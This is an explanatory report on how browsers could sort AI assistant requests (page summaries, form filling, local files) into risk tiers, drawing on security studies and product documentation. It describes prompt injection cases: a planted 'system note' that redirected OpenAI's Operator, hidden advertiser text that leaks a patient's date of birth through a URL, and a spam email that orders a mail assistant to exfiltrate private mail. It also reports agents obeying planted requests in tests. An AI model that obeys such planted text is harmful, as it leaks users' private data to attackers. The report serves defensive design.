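# Risk tiers for AI assistants in web browsers: page summaries, form filling and local files

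## What can a browser assistant reach, and why do requests differ in risk?

A browser assistant is an AI model connected to a web browser so that it can read pages and, in some products, act on them by clicking, typing and moving between sites. Researchers also use the names "agentic browser" and "web-use agent". The user types a request in ordinary language, usually in a panel beside the page. Requests that look much the same in that panel can require very different access. The assistant needs only the text of an article to summarize it, but it may need the user's accounts, personal details and stored documents to complete a form.

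Such assistants became widely available during 2026. Google extended Gemini, its assistant for the Chrome browser, to more countries in June (Diaz, 2026, *Gemini in Chrome is on the way*), to the UK in July (Bonggolto, 2026, *Gemini is officially rolling out to Google Chrome users in the UK*) and to Android phones across the US in August (Sood, 2026, *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*). Page summaries come with the basic feature, but auto browse, which carries out multi-step tasks in Chrome, requires a paid plan. On 4 December, McNeal (2026) reported in *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* that Google had opened it to subscribers on a cheaper plan, though only in the US and India. A Google vice-president said he had used auto browse to fill in a school lottery form of more than ten pages.

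OpenAI first launched its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025 and then scheduled it to stop working on 9 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* that its functions moved into the ChatGPT desktop app. Atlas still matters because several of the security studies tested it.

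A patient might open a clinic's website and ask the assistant to summarise the page, then fill in the registration form, then attach an insurance document from the computer. The access each request requires depends on how the assistant works, where it runs and which boundaries it can cross.

### The parts of an assistant and its working cycle

*Site Isolation is Dead*, by Lee, Keum and colleagues, describes a pattern common to two open-source browsers and seven Chrome extensions (add-ons that users install). The user types a request into a task panel, which passes it to a background process. That process writes a query and sends it over the internet to an AI model. Web pages run in separate renderer processes, which the browser treats as untrusted because anyone can publish a web page and some pages contain hostile code. Message channels carry page content from the renderers to the background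 process.

In this arrangement, the model returns text that describes an operation, such as reading a page or entering a word in a box, and ordinary software carries it out. These operations are the assistant's tools, and some reach beyond the browser. Sood notes that Gemini in Chrome can pull information from Google's Calendar and Keep apps. Because the software handles each operation, it can apply a fixed rule to block one, regardless of the model's output.

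*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the parts work in a cycle. The software sends the content of the current page to the model, together with the user's original task. The model returns an instruction, such as to click the "Continue" button. The software carries it out, the page changes, and the cycle repeats with the new content. Older automation tools such as Selenium follow a script that a programmer wrote in advance, whereas an assistant works out its steps as it goes, so nobody has a full list of them when the user presses Enter. A summary may take a single round, but a ten-page form takes many, and any page along the way can change what the assistant does next.

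Products also differ in how they show a page to the model. Some send the Document Object Model, the browser's internal tree of headings, links, buttons and boxes, while others send a screenshot or both. Screenshots let an assistant read text inside pictures that it can miss if it works only from the tree, including any text an attacker has put there.

### Where the assistant runs

Shapira and colleagues sort assistants into three deployments, which differ mainly in what the assistant finds already open to it.

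| Deployment | Accounts and saved logins | Files on the user's computer | Product in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the user's active browser, as an extension | Open tabs, signed-in sessions and stored logins | Only if the user permits it | Do Browser |
| In a fresh browser on the user's machine | None at the start, but the user can sign in during a task | Yes | Browser Use |
| On a remote machine | None at the start, though some products keep logins that the user enters | No | OpenOperator, OpenAI Operator |

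A fresh browser starts without cookies, the small pieces of data that websites use to recognise signed-in visitors. It isn't necessarily safe, because it still runs on the user's machine, and the product in the study could read local files by default.

Which attacks are possible also depends on the deployment. Shapira and colleagues list nine kinds. Four need no special access and apply to every deployment: stopping the task early, trapping the assistant in a loop, sending it to another site, and making it return a false answer. The other five need something more, such as a signed-in account, a stored password or access to files. For instance, an attacker can switch on the camera only through an extension, which inherits permissions the user gave to a video-call site. Running the assistant on a remote machine therefore rules out some harms, even though the model is just as easy to deceive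 there.

One brand name can now cover all three deployments. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a Chrome extension that uses the person's existing profile, cookies and open tabs; a built-in browser that keeps its own state; and a cloud browser that runs remotely. Someone who knows only that ChatGPT is doing a task therefore knows very little about what it can reach. That reach can also change over time. 9to5Mac reports that the built-in browser supports website logins, autofill and password management and keeps its state between uses, so a browser that starts out empty can gain access as the person uses it.

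An extension could use any account the clinic patient is already signed in to. A cloud browser could reach only the clinic's public pages until the patient signed in there, and it could not fetch the insurance document from the patient's computer.

### Origins, and how an assistant crosses between them

According to Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, browser security depends on the sandbox and the same-origin policy. The sandbox stops a page's code from reaching the user's device directly. The same-origin policy stops one site's content from reading or changing another's. If someone has a bank and a malicious site open in neighbouring tabs, the malicious site cannot read the bank's page or its cookies, even if it displays the bank inside a frame (a window within the page that loads another page).

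An origin is the combination of scheme, host and port in a page's address, which *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes as o(w) = (scheme, host, port) for a page w. When a script on one page tries to read data that belongs to another, the browser allows the access only if all three parts match. Two pages in different folders of one site have the same origin. Their origins would differ if one used http and the other https, if only one host name included "www", or if one used port 80 and the other port 8080.

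The policy governs only what scripts do automatically. In a standard browser, a user who wants a bank account number on another page has to copy and paste it there, according to a University of Washington news article. The policy permits this, and the user knows what information is going where.

An assistant can copy information between sites for the user. Lee and colleagues give the example of a user who has a news article open in one tab and Gmail in another, and who asks for an email summarising the article. The assistant must read the article, send its text to an outside model and write the summary into Gmail. The same-origin policy does not block this, because no script on the article's page reads anything from Gmail.

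The assistant carries data between sites in its interaction history, a running record of the user's instructions, what the assistant has seen and what it has replied. The model receives this record as context, so text from one site can still be there when it types on the next. Wang and colleagues tested whether this causes leaks when no attacker is involved. They placed a page from one site in a frame on another, then gave an open-source assistant, BrowserOS, tasks such as summarising the whole page and writing the summary into a text box. Data from the framed site ended up in the outer site in every run, with all three models they tried. When the assistant visited the two pages one after the other, with no hostile text on either, nothing leaked. In these tests, having data from two sites in the history did not cause a leak unless the request covered both sites at once.

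Banning all crossings between sites would stop the leak, but it would also prevent much useful work. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, who found wide differences in what seven products can access, note that a user may expect a summary to include framed content, or may need facts from several tabs. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits recommends extending the same-origin policy to assistants. The difficulty is telling which crossings a user asked for.

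### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when a model wrongly treats text in a page or file as an instruction. This can happen because the model receives both the user's request and the page's content as text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes current defences as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not inherently make one.

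In a harmless example, Shapira and colleagues built a website about European cities and posted a comment on it, worded as a system note, that described the page as "deprecated" and linked to an "updated" version. OpenAI's Operator, an assistant that ran on a remote machine, followed the link and landed on BBC News. The comment was worded as help with the task rather than as an order to ignore the user, and the researchers found that this style set off fewer warnings than blunt commands. Their success rates, between 80% and 100%, come from models of 2025 and are weak evidence of how often the same wording would work now.

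The harm was limited to a wrong page because the comment asked for nothing worse. When Wang and colleagues planted instructions on one site that asked for private data from another, all five assistants they tested copied the data across in at least some runs. In effect, the planted text did something the browser would have stopped a script on the page from doing.

Developers train models to resist such text, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner call this an arms race in which new attacks keep defeating known defences. That is a reason to consider what the assistant can reach as well as how well it resists attacks.

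### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a protected directory, which held the company's billing records too, so the staff gave it permission to write there. When a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

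Hardy argues that the code was correct when written and became wrong when the compiler gained its extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the directory it could write to, but no way to specify which it was using. One possible fix, checking for forbidden file names, would have required changing the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Another, a command that let a program switch between two authorities, helped until some programs needed more than two. By Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file had fourteen "ands" and "ors".

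Hardy's answer was the capability, a specific permission to perform an operation on an object. In his design, a capability both identifies a file and authorises the program to write to it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user with no capability for the billing file would have none to give, so typing the file's name would not let the compiler write to it. The term can be confusing because in AI "capability" usually means how able a model is. Habitat Chronicles (2017), a blog that explains the idea in plain language, advises readers to focus on the ideas rather than the word.

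The opposite arrangement is ambient authority, which is access that a program has merely because of where it runs. The compiler had ambient authority to write anywhere in its directory. An assistant added on to an existing browser has it too, because, as Trail of Bits observes, it gains the same access to the user's data and credentials as the browser itself. If the patient has a bank account open while asking about the clinic's page, an extension may be able to reach the account too, even though the request doesn't involve it.

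The NCSC suggests viewing prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". The Record, a cybersecurity news site, mentions in its report on the warning that the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not apply to language models. Programmers can rewrite a compiler to keep its authorities separate, but they cannot yet do that reliably for a model that reads instructions and evidence in the same stream of text. They can still choose which capabilities the model has, and an assistant without the capability to open files cannot open one, whatever a page tells it to do.

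That protection only blocks actions for which the assistant lacks a capability. Once it can write in the clinic's form, a hostile comment on the same page may still get it to write the wrong thing. Hardy also warns that some systems that added capabilities to their traditional security mechanisms lost more from the combined drawbacks than they gained. This warning applies to browsers, which already have decades of other security rules.

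### Sending requests down different paths

Capability-based routing chooses how a request is approved based on the capabilities it needs. The browser identifies the operations involved and the objects they act on, then checks whether the assistant already has the necessary capabilities. If it does, the work proceeds. If not, the request goes to a check outside the model, which can allow it, refuse it or ask the user. The natural starting point is a page-only default, in which the assistant receives the current page's content but no local secrets (saved passwords, cookies, autofill data, browsing history or files).

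The name describes a design, not a standard. No known browser product uses the name, though some include parts of the design, such as Chrome's layered checks.

At the clinic, the assistant only needs to read the current page to produce the summary. It does not need access to other tabs or the patient's files, or the ability to type. If the patient has signed in, the page may show personal details, and reading it will expose them to the model.

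The assistant needs more access to fill in the registration form. It must read the form's questions and write answers into its boxes, but only on the clinic's origin. It also needs the answers, such as a date of birth or an insurance number, which the patient can type into the panel or the browser can supply from its autofill data. It does not need permission to press "Submit", a separate operation that sends everything to the clinic.

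The insurance document is stored outside the browser, on the device that the sandbox protects from web pages. To attach the document, the assistant needs to read that one file and pass it to the clinic's upload box. It does not need to see the folder that contains it.

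## How does a browser decide how risky a request is?

A browser can sort requests like the clinic patient's by risk at three points. The patient can pick a mode before typing. A classifier, which is a model that puts text into categories, can sort the request once it is typed. Or the browser can check each operation when the assistant attempts it.

A mode is the easiest option to build. The patient chooses a setting such as "read only", and the browser switches off everything the setting excludes. This is a deterministic check, so no wording on a page can change the result. But the setting applies to every request the patient makes while it is on. If the patient allows form filling for the clinic and then opens a forum, the assistant can type there too. Many people also leave such settings alone. GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, offers a read-only mode for AI tools, and about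 17% of users turn it on, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a common method of connecting models to tools.

A browser can use a classifier to treat each request differently, so the patient doesn't have to choose. The classifier might allow "summarise this page" and flag "attach my insurance card". It will also make mistakes, and their effect depends on how rare risky requests are.

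### What a classifier's mistakes add up to

Suppose users make 10,000 requests, of which 2% need a file from the computer. A classifier flags 95% of the requests that need files (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of those that don't (its specificity). These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any classifier that detects something rare.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
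| Needs a file | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Does not need a file | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 680 flags are right, or about 28%. Requests that don't need files outnumber the others by 49 to 1, so a 5% error rate among them produces more flags than a 95% success rate among the rest. If p is the share of requests that need files, the share of flags that are right is:

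0.95p / (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p))

If 20% of requests were risky instead of 2%, about 83% of the flags would be right, even though the classifier is no better. A developer who tests a classifier on an even mix of safe and risky requests will therefore overestimate how often its flags will be right in ordinary use.

If the browser asked the user about file access every time the classifier flagged a request, 490 of its 680 questions would be about files that nobody needed. The ten requests that the classifier missed matter more if the browser relaxes its later checks on requests the classifier didn't flag.

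### Why the browser also has to check operations

Even a classifier that never misread a request would not know what the task will involve. Suppose a patient types "finish my registration". One clinic's form might need three more answers, while another's might ask for a scan of an insurance card on its fourth page. The assistant learns what the form requires only as it works through it.

Prompt injection widens this gap. The patient asks for a summary, and the classifier correctly passes the request as harmless. A comment on the page then leads the assistant to try to open the patient's email. The classifier has already run by then, and its input didn't include the comment. The browser can still catch the attempt to open the email.

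A tool's name isn't enough to determine how risky a request is. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), which sorts AI agents' tool calls into tiers for research purposes, can place two calls to the same tool in different tiers because of their arguments, the details that the model fills in. A narrow search of someone's records is less risky than a bulk export. A valid credential might also give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions the agent may take there, according to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026).

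Some operation checks are easy to make deterministic. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026), which proposes that sites publish rules for visiting agents, separates rules about elements from rules about behaviour. Software can enforce "do not click the 'Post' button" by comparing each click with a list, but enforcing "do not impersonate an admin" requires someone to judge what counts as impersonation. Clicks are also hard to check when nobody has labelled the buttons. Under a proposal for WebDriver BiDi, a protocol that lets programs control browsers, software cannot distinguish a delete button from any other.

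A model-based check can fill part of this gap. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) describes Veer, a system that checks an assistant's proposed action before the browser carries it out. Veer predicts what the action would commit the user to, records the state before and after, and notes whether the user could reverse it. It then labels the action authorised, unauthorised or uncertain. If the label is "uncertain", the browser can stop and ask the user instead of guessing.

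Veer's model can also err, so how the browser uses its output matters. *AIRGuard* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions as they run, lets a risk estimate make enforcement stricter, for instance by moving an action from "allow" to "ask the user", but never lets it authorise something that the task or policy did not already cover. If the estimate is uncertain, the system escalates.

The same rule would make the imperfect file classifier usable. A false flag would lead to closer scrutiny, but not necessarily a question to the user. A miss would not give the assistant access to any files, because the assistant would still have to pass a check when it tried to read one. A mode sets an upper limit on access that neither check can raise.

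### The criteria for a tier

Published schemes rate an operation's risk by four main criteria: whether it reads or writes, how sensitive the data is, where the data goes, and whether the user can undo the result.

*Do I Need the Cloud?* uses four risk tiers. The lowest covers read-only operations, such as searching a calendar. The second covers small changes that the user can reverse, such as drafting an email without sending it. The third covers changes that other people can see or that affect money or privacy, such as sharing a file outside an organisation. The highest covers destructive operations, such as permanently deleting a file.

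Reading is not always safer than acting, because the risk also depends on what data the agent can reach. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) ranks twelve classes of action mainly by reversibility. By reversibility alone, an unsupervised agent that only reads is less risky than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval. The scheme then adjusts for the data the agent can reach, which can raise the read-only agent's risk considerably. In a browser, reading a public article and reading a page of medical results are the same operation, but leaking the medical results would do far more harm.

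The schemes differ on which actions count as reversible. *WebOperator* (2025), a method that lets a web agent explore several routes to a goal, treats opening another page as safe because the agent can return to where it was. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, classes navigation as "undetermined" and treats any request sent over the network as external and irreversible. They differ because WebOperator is designed around whether the agent can retrace its steps, while Iqbal is concerned with what an attacker might receive. A web address can carry data, such as an insurance number added to the end, and pressing "Back" does not retrieve it. A browser that sorts requests for security therefore needs Iqbal's stricter classification.

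The model's own judgment is a poor substitute for these criteria. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models with planted requests graded by what they put at stake. Higher stakes made the agents only slightly more careful, if at all. Agents carried out planted requests in the paper's "authority" category in 45.9% of runs when the change was reversible and in 44.8% when it involved money or credentials. For prompt injections, the figures were 16.4% and 12.2%.

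For the clinic, a browser could use three tiers. The low tier covers reading the current page and opening public links. The medium tier covers writing on the current site with information the patient has typed into the panel. The high tier covers any use of local secrets and any step the patient cannot undo, such as submitting a form.

| Request | Reads or writes | Sensitivity | Destination | Can the patient undo it? | Tier |
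|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the page | Reads the page | Low if public, higher if the patient has signed in | The model's provider, then the patient | Nothing on the site changes, but the provider keeps what it has received | Low |
| Fill in the form without submitting it | Reads the questions and writes the answers | High: date of birth, insurance number | The model's provider and the clinic's page | The patient can clear the boxes, but not recall anything the page has already sent | Medium |
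| Attach the insurance document | Reads one local file and passes it to the site | High | The clinic | Only if the site waits for "Submit" before uploading | High |

The simplest way to classify a request is to give it the tier of the riskiest capability it needs. If a request r needs capabilities c₁ to cₙ, then tier(r) = max(tier(c₁), …, tier(cₙ)). Filling in the form needs a low-tier capability to read the questions and a medium-tier one to type, so the request is medium. It becomes high if the browser supplies the answers from autofill data, which is a local secret, or if the patient asks the assistant to press "Submit".

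### When harmless capabilities combine

Rating a request by its highest-tier capability works only if combining capabilities adds no risk. Suppose the patient signs in to the clinic's site and asks the assistant to summarise the page and check its links. The page shows the patient's appointments and a notice from an outside advertiser. The notice contains hidden instructions for the assistant to open a web address with the patient's date of birth added to the end. Reading the page and opening a public link are both low-tier capabilities, so the browser rates the request as low risk and doesn't ask the patient for approval. The assistant opens the address, and the advertiser's server records the date of birth.

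For an attacker to leak data through an assistant, the assistant must have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Simon Willison, a software developer, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The Model Context Protocol project describes a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, a tool that read the calendar and a tool that ran code. The project concludes that risk depends on the whole session, because whether an email search tool is dangerous depends on which other tools the agent has.

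The browser therefore needs a second rule that covers the whole session. It can keep a mark for each of the three ingredients and set it as soon as that ingredient appears. If an operation would add the last missing ingredient, the browser either puts the request in the high tier, even if the maximum is lower, or removes one of the ingredients. The marks have to stay set when the user moves to another page, because the assistant's interaction history can carry text from one site to the next.

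On the open web, the mark for untrusted content will almost always be set. Iqbal cites a survey that found third parties on 92% of pages. So in practice, the rule keeps private data away from outward channels unless the user approves.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, is a well-developed version of this idea. It names three properties of an agent:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
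- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

Meta argues that an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within a session until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If a task needs all three and the agent cannot restart with an empty context, the agent needs supervision by a person or another reliable form of checking.

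Meta illustrates the choice with an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to collect private mail and send it to the attacker. The developer can stop this attack by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, which removes [A]; by keeping it away from real private data, which removes [B]; or by having a person approve each outgoing message, which controls [C]. Meta's example of a browsing research assistant can visit any address and fill in forms, but it lacks [B] because it runs in a restricted browser with no saved sessions.

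An agent can also change which two properties it has during a session. It might first search the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens an internal system. Planted text from the search may still be in its context, but the agent can no longer send anything out.

Property [C] is broader than the outward channel in Willison's trifecta because it includes any change of state. Under Meta's rule, summarising a signed-in page involves [A] and [B], so it can go ahead without supervision as long as the assistant only reports to the patient. Filling in the form and attaching the document each involve all three properties, so the rule requires supervision for both. It does not distinguish between them, although a stricter check may well be appropriate before the browser opens a file. A browser needs both rules because they serve different purposes.

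Meta supports its rule with reasoning and hypothetical cases, not measurements. It acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance if a user confirms a warning without reading it. The rule also does not address lesser harms, such as a planted falsehood in a summary.

### How existing products sort requests

Microsoft's Edge browser lets the user pick a level, then sorts mainly by site. The levels apply to a feature that lets Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, click and type in the browser. Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot* describes them as follows:

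| Level | When Copilot asks before working on a site |
|---|---|
| Light | On most sites, it does not ask |
| Balanced (recommended) | It asks on unfamiliar or less common sites |
| Strict | It always asks |

The user can answer "Allow once", which covers a single action, or "Always allow", which gives lasting permission for that site. The user can also list sites where Copilot may act and sites where it may never act.

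Under Balanced, a small clinic's site would probably prompt a question, while a large forum might not. But a popular site can carry hostile text from anyone who posts there. Iqbal points to cases where hidden instructions in Reddit posts led assistants to leak login codes and card numbers. The browser also can't learn much about the task from the site alone. Permission to work on the clinic's site does not distinguish between reading its opening hours and typing in an insurance number.

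Edge covers some of this gap with checks on operations. At every level, Copilot cannot access saved passwords, autofill data or wallet information while it browses. Microsoft also says Copilot asks for the user's attention for actions such as making purchases or bookings, sending emails and deleting calendar events. However, Copilot can use cookies, so it is already signed in to any site where the user is signed in.

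OpenAI's Lockdown Mode focuses on the ways ChatGPT can send data out. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. The announcement also introduced "Elevated Risk" labels, which warn users about certain features but leave them on, whereas Lockdown Mode deterministically switches features off. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites, is disabled.

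In Meta's terms, Lockdown Mode restricts [C] and leaves much of [A] and [B] in place. Users can still upload private files, and OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* warns that text planted in a file or stored page can still distort an answer. OpenAI does not guarantee that the setting prevents all leaks, since connected apps and unforeseen combinations of features may still allow them.

With Lockdown Mode on, the clinic patient could upload the insurance document and ask what it covers, but could not have agent mode fill in the form. The patient would have to turn Lockdown Mode off for that chat, which would also lift its other restrictions. A capability-based design would instead grant permission to type on the clinic's site and keep the other restrictions in place.

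OpenAI makes finer distinctions in its advice to administrators who choose which connected apps people may use in Lockdown Mode. It sorts app actions by who might see the result:

| Risk class | App actions |
|---|---|
| High | Any reading or writing through an untrusted app; writing through a trusted app when an attacker might see the effect |
| Medium | Reading through a trusted app; searching an index that administrators manage; writing through a trusted app when only trusted people can see the effect |

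OpenAI lists no low-risk class. It places reading through a trusted app in the medium class because the app can supply private data that an attacker could steal by another route. The same concern motivates a combination rule. Adding a note to a private document and posting it on a public page are both writing, but they fall into different classes because their audiences differ.

### When a site describes its own tools

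Edge and Lockdown Mode rely on rules set by the company or the user, whereas WebMCP, a proposed standard, relies on websites to declare tools, such as one for checking out. An assistant can then call the tool instead of working out which buttons to press. Sites can try WebMCP through a public Chrome trial, according to Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP*. The standard remains unfinished, and an April 2026 draft of the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* had no text under its security and privacy heading.

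A site can label its tools using categories that resemble the criteria for a tier. Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends that sites use `readOnlyHint` for tools that change nothing, `consequentialHint` for important or irreversible actions such as transferring money, and `untrustedContentHint` for tools that return text from users or outside sources. A browser could use the last label to set its mark for untrusted content.

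Sites write these labels themselves, so the labels may be wrong. In a post to a security mailing list of the web standards body W3C, Jones (2025) quoted the WebMCP group's acknowledgement that a tool's behaviour may not match its declared intent. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested models with a stand-in for Chrome's version of WebMCP. They found that a false read-only label could lead models to call a malicious tool, though how often this happened varied greatly with the set-up.

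An honest site can mislead too. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025) describes a shop with a tool called "finalizeCart". A user who wants to review a basket could end up buying its contents, because the name could mean either. The paper also describes a dress search tool that asks for size and price, but also for the user's age, location and whether she is pregnant. An assistant that knows these details may supply them all, so a search that seems only to read information gives the shop a profile of the user.

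Advice varies on how far to trust the labels. In separate guidance for people who build assistants, Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends assuming that a tool changes something unless its description or label clearly indicates otherwise. Model Context Protocol, whose own tool labels prompted a similar debate, is more cautious. It says a read-only label from an untrusted source does not justify skipping a confirmation, and it recommends network controls or sandboxing for anything that needs a guarantee.

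A browser visits sites that nobody has vetted, so the cautious position suits it better. AIRGuard's one-way rule also applies. The browser can ask the patient before using a tool that the clinic labels as consequential, but it should still check what a tool attempts when the clinic labels it as read-only.

### Sorting by what an element is

Browsers already work out what each element on a page is, such as a link, a button or a paragraph, and what it can do. Iqbal built a system called INTACT that checks operations using this information instead of the element's wording.

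INTACT first records who made each element of a page. This is difficult because a browser treats anything a script writes into a page as part of that page, even if the script came from an advertiser, so INTACT traces each element to the script that created or changed it. It then uses 76 fixed rules to assign the element's capabilities, such as accepting a click or sending a request, and 14 more to adjust them for context. For example, a disabled button can no longer accept clicks.

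The model then plans the task one element at a time. Its input is the user's request, the current element and a log of the operations chosen so far, with no text from any other element. It decides whether the task needs the element and, if so, whether to click it, type in it or select an option. Ordinary software carries out the step only if the element supports it, and asks the user before acting on third-party content. A planted paragraph containing an instruction to click "Delete account" therefore fails, because the model processes the paragraph by itself and there is nothing in it to click.

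Iqbal first tested the tracing on the home pages of 1,270 sites, collected in September 2026. The browser's standard method attributed an average of 10% of a page's elements to third parties, while INTACT attributed 22.7%. The standard method missed 58.7% of third-party elements, including most of those that accept text or submit forms. This is another weakness of sorting by site, because permission to act on a site can extend to elements added by outside scripts.

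Iqbal then planted one attack on each of 1,091 pages and instructed the model to obey planted text, to see what a fully deceived assistant could do. A conventional planner, which reads the whole page at once, followed the attack on 797 pages (73.1%). With INTACT, 140 attacks (12.8%) produced a step in the plan, and each of those could at most lead to a question for the user. Because Iqbal told the model to comply, the comparison measures how much the design limits the damage, not how often ordinary assistants fall for attacks.

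The results depended on the kind of attack. In 546 cases, the planted text was an instruction to copy data from the page into the attacker's text box. The conventional planner copied the data in 345 of these cases, and INTACT copied it in none. But 132 of these attacks still led INTACT to produce a step, most often a click on the attacker's "Continue" button, which looked like a normal part of a form. The user would then have to recognise the button as suspicious.

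INTACT would ask such questions fairly rarely during ordinary work. It would not have interrupted 979 of the 1,091 tasks without an attack. Of the other 112 tasks, 58 involved cookie-consent dialogs and 22 involved the site's own material, which INTACT misclassified as a third party's because it came from a different domain.

The loss in usefulness is less certain. An AI judge found 40 tasks (3.7%) on which only the conventional planner chose suitable elements. But the judge was the same model as the planner and could not reach a verdict on about a third of the plans, and Iqbal did not carry out any of the plans. The judge also rated 10% of INTACT's plans inappropriate, against 4.9% of the conventional ones, so the real loss may exceed 3.7%.

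INTACT took a median of 83 seconds to plan a task, versus 2.5 seconds for the conventional planner, because it made 55 calls to the model instead of one. The price per task roughly doubled but stayed below half a cent. Iqbal estimates that running calls in parallel would cut the time to 12.5 seconds, but has not built that version.

INTACT also assumes that the site is honest and trusts whatever its server delivers. If a clinic stored a visitor's comment and sent it out as part of its page, INTACT would treat the comment as the clinic's. The comment still could not direct a click elsewhere on the page, but the browser would not ask before following a link inside it. INTACT's labels also do not capture what an action means to the user. They identify a button that sends a request, but another check, or the patient, must establish whether the request books or cancels an appointment.

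## What may the assistant see when it only summarises a page?

Under the page-only default, the browser sends the model only the patient's request and the clinic page's text, title and address. No standard sets the exact list, so the one below is based on what a summary needs and what researchers have seen real products expose.

| Data | Does the model receive it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the current page, from the page's own origin | Yes | The summary depends on it |
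| Title and address | Yes, except anything after a question mark in the address | That part can contain search terms or login codes |
| Content framed from other origins | No | It belongs to another site, which may be hostile or may show private data |
| Text the user has typed into the page, including masked passwords | No | The user may not have sent it to the site yet |
| Other tabs | No | They may show a bank account or an inbox |
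| Cookies | No | Someone who copies a login cookie may be able to use the account |
| Saved passwords and autofill data | No | A summary never needs them |
| Browsing history | No | It can reveal illnesses, debts or plans |
| Clipboard | No | It may hold a password that the user has just copied |
| Files on the computer | No | They have nothing to do with the page |
| Browser settings | No | An assistant that can change settings may be able to loosen its own limits |

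Even to summarise a page, most products send its text off the user's computer. Help Net Security's *Browser agents don't always respect your privacy choices* covers a study of eight browser agents. Seven ran their models on the provider's servers and sent the provider detailed information about the browser's state and each page the user visited. A patient who asks for a summary of a test result therefore discloses it to the provider, unless the model runs on the patient's own computer.

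### Data the model never receives

A browser can protect data by not sending it to the model, or by sending it with an instruction not to use it. Suppose the patient has a bank account open in another tab. If the browser sends both tabs and tells the model to use only the clinic's, the bank balance is still in the model's context, and an attacker can plant text on the clinic's page to try to make the model reveal it. Sending only the clinic's tab prevents this because the model never receives the balance.

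When Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers in early 2026, they recorded what each assistant did, because they often could not tell whether a refusal came from the software or from the model's training. Firefox was an exception. When the user clicks "Summarize page", the browser writes a fixed prompt that contains the tab's title and the outer page's text. The prompt appears in the chat, so the user can read everything the model receives about the page.

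ChatGPT Atlas's results were harder to interpret. Outside its agent mode, it sometimes included framed content in its summaries during early trials, but consistently left it out in the official ones. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suspect that the model's guardrails, rather than the browser's design, kept the content out. Such guardrails can disappear with the next model, and more cleverly worded text can get past them.

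A browser can use a login cookie to fetch a page without showing the cookie to the model. The model then cannot leak the cookie, but it still receives any private information on the page, such as a patient's name and next appointment. "No access to cookies" could therefore mean either that the model cannot read them or that the assistant loads the page signed out. The second would protect the patient much more.

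For any page that an assistant fetches by itself, Trail of Bits recommends running the assistant's tools in a separate browser, or a minimal browser engine, with no access to the user's cookies, history or local storage. The company admits that this removes much of the convenience, because the assistant could no longer use accounts the user is already signed in to. Users could sign in again inside the separate browser when a task needed it.

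### A precedent in browser extensions

Browser extensions raised a similar problem before assistants did. An extension that saves clippings from web pages needs access to a page only when the user clicks its button, but Google explains that it would once have had to request full, persistent access to every website. An attacker who took over the extension would get all of that access too.

Chrome's `activeTab` permission gives an extension access to the current tab only when the user invokes it, by clicking its button, choosing it from a menu, pressing its keyboard shortcut or accepting its suggestion in the address bar. The access ends when the user closes the tab or goes to another site. In Google's example, an extension that the user invokes on example.com keeps its access on another page of example.com but loses it on chromium.org. An attacker who took over the extension would have to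 wait for the user to invoke it, and would then get access to a single tab.

The browser also does not store these grants, according to *Extension Permissions*, the documentation for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. It does store optional permissions that the user has accepted, so if an extension gives one up and later requests it again, the browser restores it without asking the user.

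A page-only default can start and end access as `activeTab` does, when the user takes an action and when they move to another site. But `activeTab` also lets an extension run scripts in the page, change its appearance and intercept its network requests, which is more than a summariser needs, since it only has to read the page.

The other difference is what happens after access ends. When Chrome withdraws `activeTab`, the extension loses access to the tab but can retain what it has already read. An assistant keeps the page's text in its interaction history, where it can affect later answers. For the default to hold when the patient moves from the clinic's site to a forum, the browser would have to give the model a fresh context as well as a new tab.

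### What Edge withholds

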